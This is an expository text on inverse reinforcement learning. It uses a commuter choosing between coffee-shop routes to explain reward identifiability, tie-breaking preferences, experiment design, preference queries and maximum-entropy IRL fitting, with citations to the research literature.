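| Shop A to work | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shop B to work | 0 | 10 | 12.44 | 10 |
| Return by route A | −2.30 | 10 | 10 | 7.80 |
| Return by route B | −0.11 | 12.20 | 12.20 | 10 |

All four reward functions produce the same behaviour, and in all four route B is worth 2.20 more than route A (apart from rounding). The analyst can therefore tell that the person values route B more and, at $\beta = 1$, by how much. But however many more mornings of this commute the analyst observes, they can't tell whether the person enjoys a quiet shop, enjoys the walk that follows it or can't stand loud music.

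### An older result from economics

Economists working on dynamic discrete choice faced the same problem. Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026) credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with showing in 2002 that, for fixed transition probabilities and a fixed discount factor, two reward functions with the same choice probabilities differ only by a term that depends on the state. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch gave the corresponding theorem for the entropy model in 2021. Both theorems set the same limit because the discrete choice and entropy models give identical choice probabilities.

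Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use the first column of the table, $\log \pi$, as a pseudo-reward. It contains nothing about coffee or work, but it gives the right difference in value between any two policies in the same environment. An analyst who only wants to know whether this person values B over A can therefore use it without deciding which reward function is the real one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same pseudo-reward and extend the identifiability results to environments with continuous states and actions.

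To get a single reward function, economists add a normalisation. Magnac and Thesmar name one action in each state, the anchor, whose reward is already known. In a well-known model of when a bus company should replace its engines, the anchor is "replace the engine", because the analyst specifies the cost of a new engine in advance. If every anchor has a reward of 0 and the anchors on the commute are "take A" at home and "walk on" at each shop, then "take B" has a reward of 2.20. Van der Laan and colleagues allow a more general rule, which fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy. If the reference policy at home chooses A and B equally often and the average reward is 0, then "take A" gets −1.10 and "take B" gets 1.10, which are also 2.20 apart.

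Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation, not a restriction, because for any choice probabilities that give every action a nonzero chance, some reward function with those anchors fits them. But the anchor does affect how the learned rewards should be interpreted, since giving both walks a reward of 0 assigns the entire preference to the first step, even if the commuter's pleasure comes from the walk.

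A real restriction on the reward function can narrow the possibilities further, if it is true. Suppose rewards depend only on where the commuter is, and the commuter collects the reward for a place on leaving it. Both actions at home must then have the same immediate reward, so the preference must come from a difference in reward between the shops. Being at shop B must be worth $2.197/0.9 = 2.44$ more than being at shop A, as in the third column of rewards. This restriction rules out the possibility that the commuter simply likes setting off along route B.

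### One record, three readings

An analyst will interpret the commuter's record quite differently depending on what they assume about ties. Suppose again that the probabilities are known exactly, and compare a commuter who takes B on nine mornings in ten with one who takes it every morning.

| Assumption about the participant | B on 9 mornings in 10 | B every morning |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, and uses every optimal action | A and B have equal value | B has the higher value, by an unknown amount |
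| Optimal, and breaks ties by any fixed rule | A and B have equal value | B has at least the value of A |
| Boltzmann-rational | B is worth $2.197/\beta$ more | No finite difference fits best |

If the commuter takes one route nine times in ten, both versions of the optimality model fail to capture the preference, because they don't account for how often the commuter takes each route. Skalse and Abate define their optimal participant as one who takes all optimal actions equally often. Taken literally, this definition rules out a nine-to-one split, but they add that it amounts to assuming that every optimal action has some positive probability and that the exact probabilities carry no further information about the reward.

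Skalse and colleagues explain why theorists make this assumption. Without it, a participant could in principle encode their entire reward function in the decimal places of a choice probability, and an analyst would have to allow for such codes. The assumption sensibly rules them out, but it also discards information about how often someone picks each of several optimal actions, which is where a tie-breaking preference would appear.

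The Boltzmann-rational reading keeps the frequencies. The difference in value is the logarithm of the ratio of B trips to A trips, divided by $\beta$, which here is $\ln 9/\beta = 2.197/\beta$. Skalse and colleagues show that the same kind of calculation recovers every action's advantage from the policy. But even unlimited data can't separate the size of the preference from $\beta$. Van der Laan and colleagues make the same point about the entropy model and set the noise level to 1 by convention.

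Demonstrations can reveal the size of a preference relative to something else the participant cares about. Suppose the commuter takes route B nine times as often as A, and A three times as often as the park. Then B's lead over A is $\ln 9/\beta$ and A's lead over the park is $\ln 3/\beta$, so the first is twice the second whatever $\beta$ is. If the park is worse than A only because it lacks coffee, the commuter values quiet twice as much as coffee. That assumption needs defending, since the commuter may have feelings about the park too.

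When the commuter takes B every morning, the Boltzmann formula divides by zero. The probability of ten B's in a row is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta\,(Q_B - Q_A))}\right)^{10}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the probability of ten B's in a row is 93.5% for a reward difference of 5 and 99.95% for a difference of 10. Every increase in the difference fits the data slightly better, so the best estimate grows without limit unless the analyst adds a penalty on large rewards. Kang and van der Laan and colleagues both exclude this case by requiring every action's probability to stay above some positive minimum. The ten mornings still give a lower bound on the difference, since a difference below $1.05/\beta$ would produce ten B's in a row less than 5% of the time.

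The optimality model has a different problem with a commuter who always takes B. If the analyst assumes that an optimal person would use every optimal action, the absence of A proves that A is worse. Without that assumption, A might be just as good, and the commuter might take B out of habit. Skalse and colleagues note that the analyst then can't rule out a reward function that is zero everywhere, because every action is optimal under it. Ng and Russell made the same point in 2000.

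Skalse and Abate discuss such fixed habits in an appendix. A participant who acts optimally may have several optimal policies to choose from, but a behavioural model has to predict one. They suggest assuming that the participant has some fixed method of breaking ties, without assuming what it is. A conclusion about the reward is then safe only if it holds for every possible method. For the commuter who always takes B, the only safe conclusion is that B is at least as good as A, which is true whether the commuter loves quiet or doesn't care about it.

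Skalse and Abate's fixed method applies to ties under the participant's own reward, $R_H$, as well as ties under the task reward. For example, a commuter's $R_H$ might give routes A and B a reward of 10 each, yet the commuter always takes B out of habit. $R_H$ does not represent this stable leaning, so recovering $R_H$ perfectly would not reveal it.

For some purposes, it hardly matters if the analyst wrongly assumes that this commuter would use every optimal action. Skalse and colleagues observe that the learned reward function still won't make any bad action optimal. A program that optimises this function will take route B every morning, as the commuter does, and get to work with a coffee. The mistake matters if someone reads the function as evidence that the commuter likes quiet.

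### How much ten mornings can show

Real records are short, so chance is another possible explanation for a leaning. An indifferent commuter who tosses a fair coin each morning takes B at least nine times in ten with probability

$$\frac{10 + 1}{2^{10}} = 1.1\%.$$

The probability of five B's in five mornings is $1/2^5 = 3.1\%$. These figures apply if the analyst had predicted a leaning towards B. If the analyst would have counted an equally strong leaning towards A as equally good evidence, the probabilities double to 2.1% and 6.3%. An analyst who studies 100 indifferent commuters for ten mornings each should expect about two of them to show a nine-to-one split or stronger in either direction.

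The size of the preference is harder to estimate than its direction. With $\beta = 1$ and a true probability of 0.9, the difference in value estimated from ten mornings has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{10 \times 0.9 \times 0.1} = 1.05$, against a true difference of 2.20. Forty mornings would halve the standard error. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the same rate holds when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. Their measure of error excludes changes in the reward that have no effect on behaviour, so more data doesn't remove the limits on identifiability.

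All these calculations assume that the demonstrations are independent, but a person's choices on successive mornings usually aren't. Someone who took B yesterday knows the way, may have a loyalty card there, and hasn't heard whether A has changed its music. Roadworks or rain can favour one route for a week. People in an experiment may also repeat an earlier choice because they remember it and want to seem consistent.

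Even a mild tendency to repeat oneself can undermine the test. Suppose an indifferent commuter tosses a coin on the first morning, then repeats the previous day's choice with probability 0.9 on each later morning. In the long run, they take each route half the time. But the probability that they take B on all of the first five mornings is $0.5 \times 0.9^4 \approx 33\%$, compared with 3.1% in the coin-toss calculation. The probability that they take B on at least nine of the first ten is 26%, compared with 1.1%.

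A longer record would distinguish this commuter from someone who strongly prefers B, because the long runs of B would alternate with long runs of A. It wouldn't help with someone who tosses a coin once and always sticks with the result, because that person's record would be identical to that of someone with a strong preference, however long it got. To tell the two apart, the analyst would have to interrupt the habit or watch how the person starts a new task.

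### When the direction is identifiable

With unlimited data from a single environment, an analyst can tell which of two tied options the participant values more if the following conditions hold.

- The participant keeps reaching the decision. Nothing in the record of someone who avoids the park bears on whether they would walk past the lake.
- The participant chooses higher-valued options more often. If this is true, choosing B more often than A means that B has the higher value under $R_H$. The analyst doesn't need to know $\beta$ or the exact formula for the choice probabilities.
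- Both options lead to the same range of later choices, or the analyst knows how the participant values having a choice.
- The participant's leaning comes from the value they put on the options and not from a fixed habit. If they use both options, a rule such as "always take the left-hand road" can't be the whole explanation. If they use only one, the analyst has to assume that they would sometimes have used the other had it been equally good.
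- The participant's choices don't depend on earlier choices, or the analyst includes the earlier choices in the description of the state.

The condition about later choices can reverse the conclusion about which route a person values more. When shop B offers two equally good paths to work and shop A only one, the entropy model predicts that someone who values the routes equally will take route B on about 65% of mornings. If a commuter takes B on 60% of mornings and uses its two paths equally often, a Boltzmann analyst concludes that they value route B more, but under the entropy model they value route A more.

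Even when all the conditions hold, the analyst has identified only a preference for route B over route A. Shop B is quieter, but it may also have a friendlier barista or be on the sunny side of the street, and a reward for any of these would produce the same choices. To find out which one the commuter cares about, the analyst needs choices from situations where these features don't all occur together.

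## Designing tasks that bring the preference out

If an analyst can change the task, for example by having people play the commute as a simple computer game, they can test whether the commuter goes to shop B for the quiet, the sunshine or the barista. They can also find out how much task reward a person will give up for the preference, and whether the preference holds in other cities.

### Making sure the options are tied

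Two routes can look equal and still have different returns. Suppose routes A and B each have three steps and pass a coffee shop and a pedestrian crossing. The shop comes first on A, and the crossing comes first on B. The coffee is worth 1 and the third step is worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, route A returns $1 + 0.81 \times 10 = 9.1$, while route B returns $0.9 + 0.81 \times 10 = 9.0$ because the coffee comes one step later. Someone who maximises the task reward will always take A, and an analyst who thinks the routes are tied will mistake this for a tie-breaking preference. Before calling a choice a tie, the analyst should calculate each option's Q-value under the exact task reward, including any discounting and step penalties.

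The calculation assumes that the participant can carry out either option equally well. If the turn to shop B is hard to make, and a player misses it one time in ten and loses a coffee worth 1, route B returns 0.1 less on average for that player. This matters a great deal in robotics, where Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, point out that the controls for a robot arm often allow fewer kinds of movement than the arm can make, so people find them unintuitive. One precaution is to assign participants a route on some trials and compare their times and errors on the two routes.

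People may also favour whatever is on the left. Suppose the game puts shop B on the left in half the trials, and a participant chooses B in 90% of those trials but in only 50% of the others. The log-odds of B (the natural logarithm of the ratio of B's probability to A's) are $\ln 9 = 2.20$ when B is on the left and 0 when it is on the right. If the left bias adds a fixed amount to the log-odds when B is on the left and subtracts the same amount when B is on the right, the preference for B is the average, 1.10, and the left bias is also 1.10. Pooling the trials first would give B 70% of choices and log-odds of 0.85, which understates the preference.

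Similar arithmetic separates quiet from sunshine. In one layout, shop B is quiet and sunny, and the participant chooses it 90% of the time. In another, B is quiet but A is sunny, and the participant chooses B 75% of the time. The log-odds of choosing B are 2.20 in the first layout, which is the effect of quiet plus the effect of sunshine, and 1.10 in the second, which is the effect of quiet minus the effect of sunshine. Quiet therefore contributes 1.65 and sunshine 0.55. To separate three features, the analyst needs at least three layouts that combine them differently.

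People need to choose more than once in each layout. To keep them from repeating their last answer out of habit, the analyst can present the layouts in random order and redraw the streets between trials, so that the same key presses no longer lead to the same shop.

### Putting a price on the preference

Choices between tied routes show which one a person leans towards. To find out how much the leaning is worth, the analyst can make the preferred route worse. Suppose the commuter's reward function is the task reward plus a bonus of $p$ for the quiet route, and the analyst lowers route B's task return by an extra cost $c$. B is then worth $p - c$ more than A to the commuter, and the Boltzmann model gives

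$$\ln\frac{P(\text{B})}{P(\text{A})} = \beta\,(p - c).$$

The commuter is indifferent when $c = p$, so $p$ measures the strength of the preference in units of task reward. Suppose the commuter takes B 90% of the time at $c = 0$ and 50% of the time at $c = 2$. The 50% rate gives $p = 2$, and the 90% rate then gives $\beta = (\ln 9)/2 = 1.10$. At $c = 4$ the model predicts log-odds of $1.10 \times (2 - 4) = -2.20$, so the commuter should take B 10% of the time.

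Data at $c = 0$ determine only the product, $\beta p = 2.20$, so a commuter with $p = 2$ and $\beta = 1.10$ makes the same choices there as one with $p = 0.22$ and $\beta = 10$. A third commuter might also take B nine times in ten, but out of habit, without looking at the cost. The three take B at different rates once the analyst raises the cost.

| Extra cost $c$ | $p = 2$, $\beta = 1.10$ | $p = 0.22$, $\beta = 10$ | Habit |
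|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 75% | 0.04% | 90% |
| 2 | 50% | under 0.01% | 90% |
| 4 | 10% | under 0.01% | 90% |

Varying the cost also helps with a commuter who takes B every morning. If the cost of B is raised far enough, they should start taking A now and then, and the estimate of their preference becomes finite. An analyst who doesn't know which route a person favours can add the cost to each route in turn.

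Two costs are enough to calculate $p$ and $\beta$, but any two different percentages will fit the formula, so testing it takes a third cost. If the commuter still takes B 40% of the time at $c = 4$, the log-odds don't fall in a straight line, and the estimate $p = 2$ depends on a model that doesn't hold. Small steps in cost also help distinguish a perceived tie from a deliberate trade. Someone who perceives a tie overlooks small losses, so they should keep taking B about 90% of the time over the first few steps and drop only once the loss is large enough to notice, while someone who knowingly accepts a loss for quiet should take B a little less often at each step.

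The best costs to test depend on whether the analyst cares more about estimating $p$ or $\beta$ precisely. With 40 choices at $c = 0$ and 40 at $c = 2$, the standard error is about 0.29 for $p$ and 0.31 for $\beta$. Moving the second set to $c = 4$ lowers the standard error for $\beta$ to 0.19 but raises it for $p$ to 0.34.

The formula also assumes that the commuter values a point of task reward at one point. If they care only half as much about the task, the estimate of $\beta$ adjusts to compensate, and $p$ is still the task reward they would give up. A more serious problem arises when the penalty matters to the commuter for other reasons. A longer walk to shop B lowers the task return, but the commuter may enjoy walking, and would then seem to value quiet more than they do. Deducting points from the score is therefore a cleaner penalty than adding distance.

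### Why close decisions are worth more

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell) reaches a similar conclusion about a different kind of choice. Its setting is a person who makes yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, such as an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Suppose treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of $\theta$ and failing to treat a sick one incurs a loss of $1 - \theta$. If the patient is having a heart attack with probability $q$, the expected loss is $\theta(1 - q)$ from treating and $(1-\theta)q$ from not treating, so the best rule is to treat whenever $q \ge \theta$.

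An analyst who knows $q$ for each patient can therefore find $\theta$ by looking for the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. If the test results always leave $q$ at 0 or 1, every sensible doctor makes the same decisions whatever their $\theta$, and Laidlaw and Russell prove that no algorithm can reliably recover it from any number of cases. If uncertain cases are common, a modest number of decisions is enough. Let $f$ be the density of cases near the threshold. The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of $\theta$, with probability at least $1 - \eta$, once the number of decisions $m$ satisfies

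$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{f\,\varepsilon}.$$

The formula holds because the estimate can be off by more than $\varepsilon$ only if at least one side of the threshold has no case within $\varepsilon$ of it. The chance of this for a given side is at most $(1 - f\varepsilon)^m$, which is below $e^{-mf\varepsilon}$, and doubling this bound covers both sides. With $f = 1$, 74 decisions are enough to find $\theta$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, the analyst needs 738. Laidlaw and Russell also show that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

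Uncertainty can reveal how much a commuter values quiet in the same way. Suppose route B has a level crossing that sometimes closes for so long that the commuter misses work, which from home is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. If it closes with probability $q$, route B's expected task return is $10 - 9q$. A commuter who makes no slips and values quiet at 2 should switch to A when $q$ passes $2/9$, or 22%. If commuters always knew whether the crossing would close, all those who valued quiet between 0 and 9 would behave identically.

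These results don't require the random errors of the Boltzmann model, which Laidlaw and Russell criticise because it can't describe systematic errors. The doctor in their example may ignore part of the evidence, perhaps looking only at blood pressure and heart rate. A bound of the same form holds if the analyst knows what the doctor ignores; otherwise, the number of decisions in their bound grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$. The method does need known probabilities and a person who weighs them correctly. A commuter who exaggerates the chance of a closed crossing would switch to A too early, and the analyst would underestimate how much the commuter values quiet.

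### Rewards for use in another city

So far the analyst has changed the task to measure a preference in one environment. Learning a reward function that will guide behaviour in other environments requires data from several, even if the analyst knows the participant's policy perfectly.

The queue at shop B, which forms on half of all mornings, illustrates why. The expected reward for taking route B is 1. In a new city, the shop has a queue on 80% of mornings. Let $x$ be the reward for arriving to no queue and $y$ the reward for arriving to a queue. An adversary who wants the learned reward function to give route B an expected reward of −5 in the new city needs

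$$0.5x + 0.5y = 1, \qquad 0.2x + 0.8y = -5.$$

The solution is $x = 11$ and $y = -9$. This reward function fits the old city perfectly but leads the commuter to avoid shop B in the new one. Any other number could replace −5, because two different probability distributions always give two independent equations, which have a solution whatever the number on the right. Skalse and colleagues use this argument to prove their Theorem 4.2, which covers every action whose outcomes change.

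If rewards depend only on the state and the action, and not on the successor state, then $x$ and $y$ must be equal, and the adversary has no difference between them to exploit. But Skalse and colleagues warn that this assumption about the participant may be false. Some commuters, for example, do hate queues. The analyst can keep the simpler form by treating "at shop B with a queue" as a separate state, but then needs data that record the queues.

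Even with the simpler form, potential shaping leaves the reward partly undetermined. A commuter who takes route B on 90% of mornings may like the road to shop B, or may like the shop and the walk that follows. To find out which, the analyst can compare the commuter's choices in two cities. In the first, the left road from home leads to shop A and the right road to shop B. In the second, the destinations are swapped, and the commuter knows this. With $\beta = 1$, someone who only likes the road will take the right road on 90% of mornings in both cities, while someone who only likes the shop will take it on 90% of mornings in the first city and 10% in the second.

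Suppose the commuter takes the right road on 25% of mornings in the second city. The log-odds of taking the right road are then 2.20 in the first city and −1.10 in the second. The road's contribution is their average, 0.55, and the shop's contribution is half their difference, 1.65. These two values also predict behaviour in a third city, where roadworks mean that the right road leads to shop B on 75% of days and the left road does on 25%. The log-odds there are $0.55 + (0.75 - 0.25) \times 1.65 = 1.37$, so the commuter should take the right road on about 80% of mornings.

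Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general test of whether two environments are different enough. They assume that demonstrators in both environments share a reward function $r(s,a)$ and choose according to the entropy model. For one environment, the reward is the logarithm of the policy plus terms in an unknown value function $v$. Setting the two expressions for the same reward equal, with $\beta = 1$, gives

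$$v_1(s) - \gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[v_1(s')] - v_2(s) + \gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[v_2(s')] = \log\frac{\pi_2(a\mid s)}{\pi_1(a\mid s)}$$

for every state and action, where the subscripts refer to the two environments. These are linear equations in $2|S|$ unknowns, $|S|$ being the number of states. Adding a constant to every reward changes both value functions but neither policy, so one degree of freedom always remains. The reward is identifiable up to that constant exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank $2|S| - 1$. An analyst who knows the transition probabilities can calculate the rank before collecting any data.

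In a simulated grid of 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues made a demonstrator's moves go astray with probability 0.4 in one version and 0.2 in another. The rank condition held, and they recovered the reward up to a constant. The condition also held when the chance of going astray was the same in both versions and only the discount factor differed. The demonstrators were computed policies, so the experiments confirm the algebra but don't test whether people share a reward function across settings or choose as the entropy model assumes.

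Most uses don't require the reward function to be fully identified. The two cities with swapped roads don't show how much the commuter values visiting a shop at all, because every route passes one. This doesn't affect the prediction for the third city, but it would if the left road there led straight to work. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition for using two environments to predict behaviour in a third. The two are sufficient if a demonstrator in the third would reveal nothing further about the reward. If the condition fails, some reward function that fits both of the first two leads to suboptimal behaviour in the third.

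This weaker condition matters when part of the environment is beyond the participant's control. Rolland and colleagues call a variable exogenous if it changes independently of the participant's actions and of everything else in the state, as the weather does. They prove that when the state includes such a variable, the full reward cannot be identified from any number of demonstrators. One reason is that a general liking for sunny mornings, in the commute example, adds the same amount to every route and so never affects a choice. In a simulated grid with wind, four demonstrators under different winds were still enough to find optimal behaviour under any other distribution of wind, and further demonstrators added nothing.

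Assumptions about the reward's form can reduce the variety of environments needed. In a model of company investment with 400 states, the rank was 552, below the 799 required for identification. Rolland and colleagues could still recover the reward exactly when they assumed it was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, existing capital and investment). For the commuter, the features might be coffee, arrival, quiet and sunshine, but they have to include whatever the commuter uses to break ties.

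The analyst can also choose environments as the data come in. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied this in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). According to Rolland and colleagues' summary, a learner who keeps selecting new environments for an optimal demonstrator can find the reward up to a constant. In the commute example, swapping the roads was a good choice because the two explanations of the first city's data then led to opposite predictions. A second city with the same roads and a longer walk from both shops would not have helped the analyst tell which explanation was right.

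### Asking people directly

The analyst can show people two commutes and ask which they prefer, instead of watching them travel. The answers don't depend on how well someone can steer. They may also be closer to what the person wants from a machine, which isn't always what they do themselves. Palan and colleagues cite a study in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they drove. But Laidlaw and Russell warn that people can find it hard to judge options in the abstract, and that their answers may differ from the choices they make through experience.

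An analyst can ask separately about parts of a trip that always occur together in demonstrations, such as whether someone would rather spend ten minutes in shop A or in shop B, leaving out the walk. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people answer by the Boltzmann rule, unlimited comparisons of trip segments determine the reward for every possible step, including its size once $\beta$ is known. Comparisons of whole trips from the same starting point leave potential shaping undetermined, just as demonstrations do. However, the result for segments assumes that people judge each segment only by the reward within it, and the van experiment by Knox and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that they do.

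A question can also offer "equal" as an answer, which a morning's commute can't. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, model such answers with a threshold $t$ below which people don't perceive a difference:

$$P(\text{B}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(t + R_H(\text{A}) - R_H(\text{B})\big)}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2t} - 1)\,P(\text{A})\,P(\text{B}).$$

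$P(\text{A})$ has the same form as $P(\text{B})$, with the options swapped. At $t = 1$, the value they used, an indifferent commuter answers "equal" 46% of the time, and one who values quiet at 2.2 does so 19% of the time. If half the participants value route A at 2.2 more than route B and the other half value B at 2.2 more than A, 19% of the answers are still "equal". We can therefore tell this evenly divided group from a group of indifferent people, which a forced choice doesn't allow.

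The share of "equal" answers is less useful for detecting a weak leaning. Someone who values quiet at 0.5 answers "equal" 44% of the time, hardly less than an indifferent person. Their other answers favour B over A by about two to one, so a forced choice would show the leaning more quickly. An analyst can get both kinds of information by asking whether the routes seem equal, then asking anyone who says yes which they would take if they had to choose. Bıyık and colleagues tried the "equal" option only on simulated users, who were programmed to follow the formula. The option reduced wrong answers, but this doesn't show that the formula describes people.

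An algorithm that chooses its own questions needs some care around ties. In one common method, called volume removal, the algorithm prefers questions whose answers it can't predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same trajectory twice is then a perfect question, because each answer has a probability of one half. They recommend maximising information gain,

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big],$$

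where $w$ stands for the weights in the person's reward function and $H$ is the entropy in bits. A question is valuable if the algorithm can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently. For two identical routes the gain is $1 - 1 = 0$. If the commuter is equally likely to be someone who picks A 90% of the time or someone who picks B 90% of the time, the gain is $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. Two routes that tie on the task can therefore make an excellent question. But if the features describe only coffee and arrival, the algorithm treats the quiet route and the loud one as identical and never asks about them.

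### Two studies with people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two sources of data in a study with 15 participants, six of whom had experience in robotics. Each participant taught a robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying close to the table. They used both Bayesian IRL, which received five demonstrations, and DemPref, which starts from one demonstration and then asks 15 questions. The researchers chose these amounts so that both methods learned about equally well from a simulated user. They varied which system people used first, and tested the learned rewards with the objects in new positions.

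Participants thought the DemPref robot did the task better and said they would rather use that system again (p < 0.05 for both). They didn't find it significantly easier to use, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question. The robot trained by IRL often didn't try to reach the goal. In several cases the algorithm had put too much weight on avoiding the block, which did little harm in the training layout but kept the arm away from the goal when the block was nearer. This is weak evidence about how questions compare with demonstrations, because many participants struggled with the keyboard controls and all the demonstrations came from a single layout. Better controls and more varied layouts might have narrowed the gap.

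*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) designs both the environment and the question. Its algorithm samples several reward functions that are plausible given the answers so far, finds the best trajectory for each, and selects the pair of trajectories that would be most informative to compare. An outer search changes the environment, for example by turning a grass path into gravel, to make the best available pair more informative.

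The study tested the method with 25 participants on two tasks, carrying coffee across a cluttered table and delivering food through a street network. Each participant made six two-way choices per task with each of three systems. The table gives the median correlations between the learned rewards and the intended ones.

| System | Table | Streets |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random trajectories in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
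| Questions built around the current best estimate | 0.51 | 0.38 |

CRED's lead was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with the random system on the table task. This result supports choosing environments deliberately when there are few questions. However, Tung and colleagues gave participants the preferences, telling them to keep the coffee away from electronics and to avoid asphalt roads, and scored the learned rewards against their own preset weights.

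Neither study tested whether a method can recover a tie-breaking preference. In the robot-arm study, participants rated how well the robot did an assigned task, so a robot that ignored their personal leanings could still score well. The CRED study did contain ties, because its intended reward gave passing over fruit the same small penalty as passing over accessories. Two equally long paths that differed only in this were equally good. Participants were not offered an "equal" answer, so someone with a personal reason to protect the fruit could not show it by declining that answer. If that reason had guided their choices, its effect on the learned reward would have counted as an error. Such leanings would also have changed the score very little. The intended weights were −0.1 for fruit, −0.1 for accessories, −2 for electronics and −1 for length. If the four features vary independently and by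 the same amount, a learned reward with −0.3 for fruit and +0.1 for accessories would still have a correlation of 0.99 with the intended one.

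## Fitting the reward function

To turn a record of choices into a reward function, an analyst needs a list of features that the reward may depend on and an algorithm that finds a weight for each. Most analysts also add a penalty that keeps the weights small. Any of these decisions can create a preference between tied routes, hide one or change its apparent size.

### Maximum entropy IRL, step by step

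The standard algorithm comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each state by a list of features $f(s)$ and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $w \cdot f(s)$. Many different patterns of behaviour would match the demonstrator's average feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues choose the pattern with the highest entropy, because it contains no preference beyond what the counts require. In a deterministic task, the probability of a trajectory $\xi$ is then

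$$P(\xi) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot f(\xi))}{Z(w)},$$

where $f(\xi)$ adds up the features along the trajectory and $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, so the model predicts an even split between tied routes unless some feature tells them apart.

The algorithm finds the weights by repeating a loop.

1. Count the features in the demonstrations and average them over trips. This step happens only once.
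2. Propose weights, usually starting from zero.
3. Solve for the policy. Working backwards from the end of the task, the algorithm adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to finish from each state, and each action's share of the total is its probability.
4. Compute the expected visits. Working forwards from the start, the algorithm follows this policy and adds up the probability of being in each state.
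5. Compare the expected feature counts with the observed ones, adjust the weights and return to step 3.

The adjustment follows the gradient of the average log-likelihood $L$, which measures how well the model predicts the demonstrations:

$$\nabla L(w) = \bar{f} - \sum_s D(s)\, f(s).$$

Here $\bar{f}$ is the demonstrator's average feature count and $D(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$. If the commuter meets a feature more often than the model predicts, the loop raises that feature's weight. In a deterministic task, the log-likelihood has a single peak, so the loop can't get stuck at a lower peak.

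Suppose the commute has one feature, "quiet", which is 1 for route B and 0 for route A. With $\beta = 1$, the model predicts route B with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$. The commuter takes B on nine mornings in ten, so the average observed feature count is 0.9.

| Weight on quiet | Predicted share of B | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 2.197 | 0.90 | 0 |
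| 3 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

Fitting stops at 2.197, the $\ln 9$ given by the Boltzmann formula. If the analyst adds features for coffee and for reaching work, their weights don't change. Every trip includes one coffee and one arrival, so the observed and expected counts are both 1 and the gradient for these weights is zero. The algorithm can therefore learn only about the tie-breaker, not the task, from choices between tied routes.

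Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described the roads by 22 features, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. On trips not used for fitting, the model's most likely route shared an average of 79% of its distance with the driver's route, and it matched at least 90% of the distance on 53% of trips. Both results were better than those of any rival method. However, the team fitted one set of weights to all the drivers together. If half of them had preferred quiet streets and half busy ones, those preferences would have cancelled out. To find an individual's tie-breaking preference, the analyst has to fit that person's trips separately.

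Large tasks have too many trajectories to consider them all. Ziebart and colleagues compared each taxi trip with a fixed set of reasonably good routes, and Brown's lecture slides, *Inverse RL and Reward Learning from Preferences*, describe estimating $Z$ from a sample of trajectories. A tie-breaking preference can be learned only if that sample includes the tied alternative. If every sampled route passes shop B, the quiet feature has the same value on all of them, so its weight stays at zero.

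### What the deep version changes

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the weighted sum with a neural network $g(f(s), \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's internal weights. The algorithm still solves for a policy and computes expected visits, but it now compares visits to states instead of feature counts:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_s \big(\mu_D(s) - \mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]\big)\,\nabla_\theta\, g(f(s), \theta).$$

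The term $\mu_D(s)$ is the demonstrator's average number of visits to state $s$, and $\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$ is the model's prediction. On the commute, the first difference is +0.4 at shop B and −0.4 at shop A. Backpropagation, the usual way of training a network, turns these errors into changes in $\theta$ that raise shop B's reward and lower shop A's. The original algorithm is the special case of a network with one linear output.

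A network with "quiet" as its only input would reach the same difference of 2.197. Networks become useful when features interact. If the commuter cares about quiet only on mornings without a meeting, a weighted sum can't represent this unless the analyst adds a feature for "quiet and no meeting", but a network can learn the combination from the two separate features. In tests with simulated demonstrators that acted randomly 30% of the time, Wulfmeier and colleagues' network-based method matched the best existing methods on one benchmark and beat them on another where rewards depended on complex interactions between features.

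### What the features can express

If no feature distinguishes the routes, the model predicts an even split whatever the weights are. The observed and expected feature counts are always equal, so the gradient is zero however many mornings are observed. A neural network has the same limitation because it receives the same input for both routes and therefore gives them the same reward.

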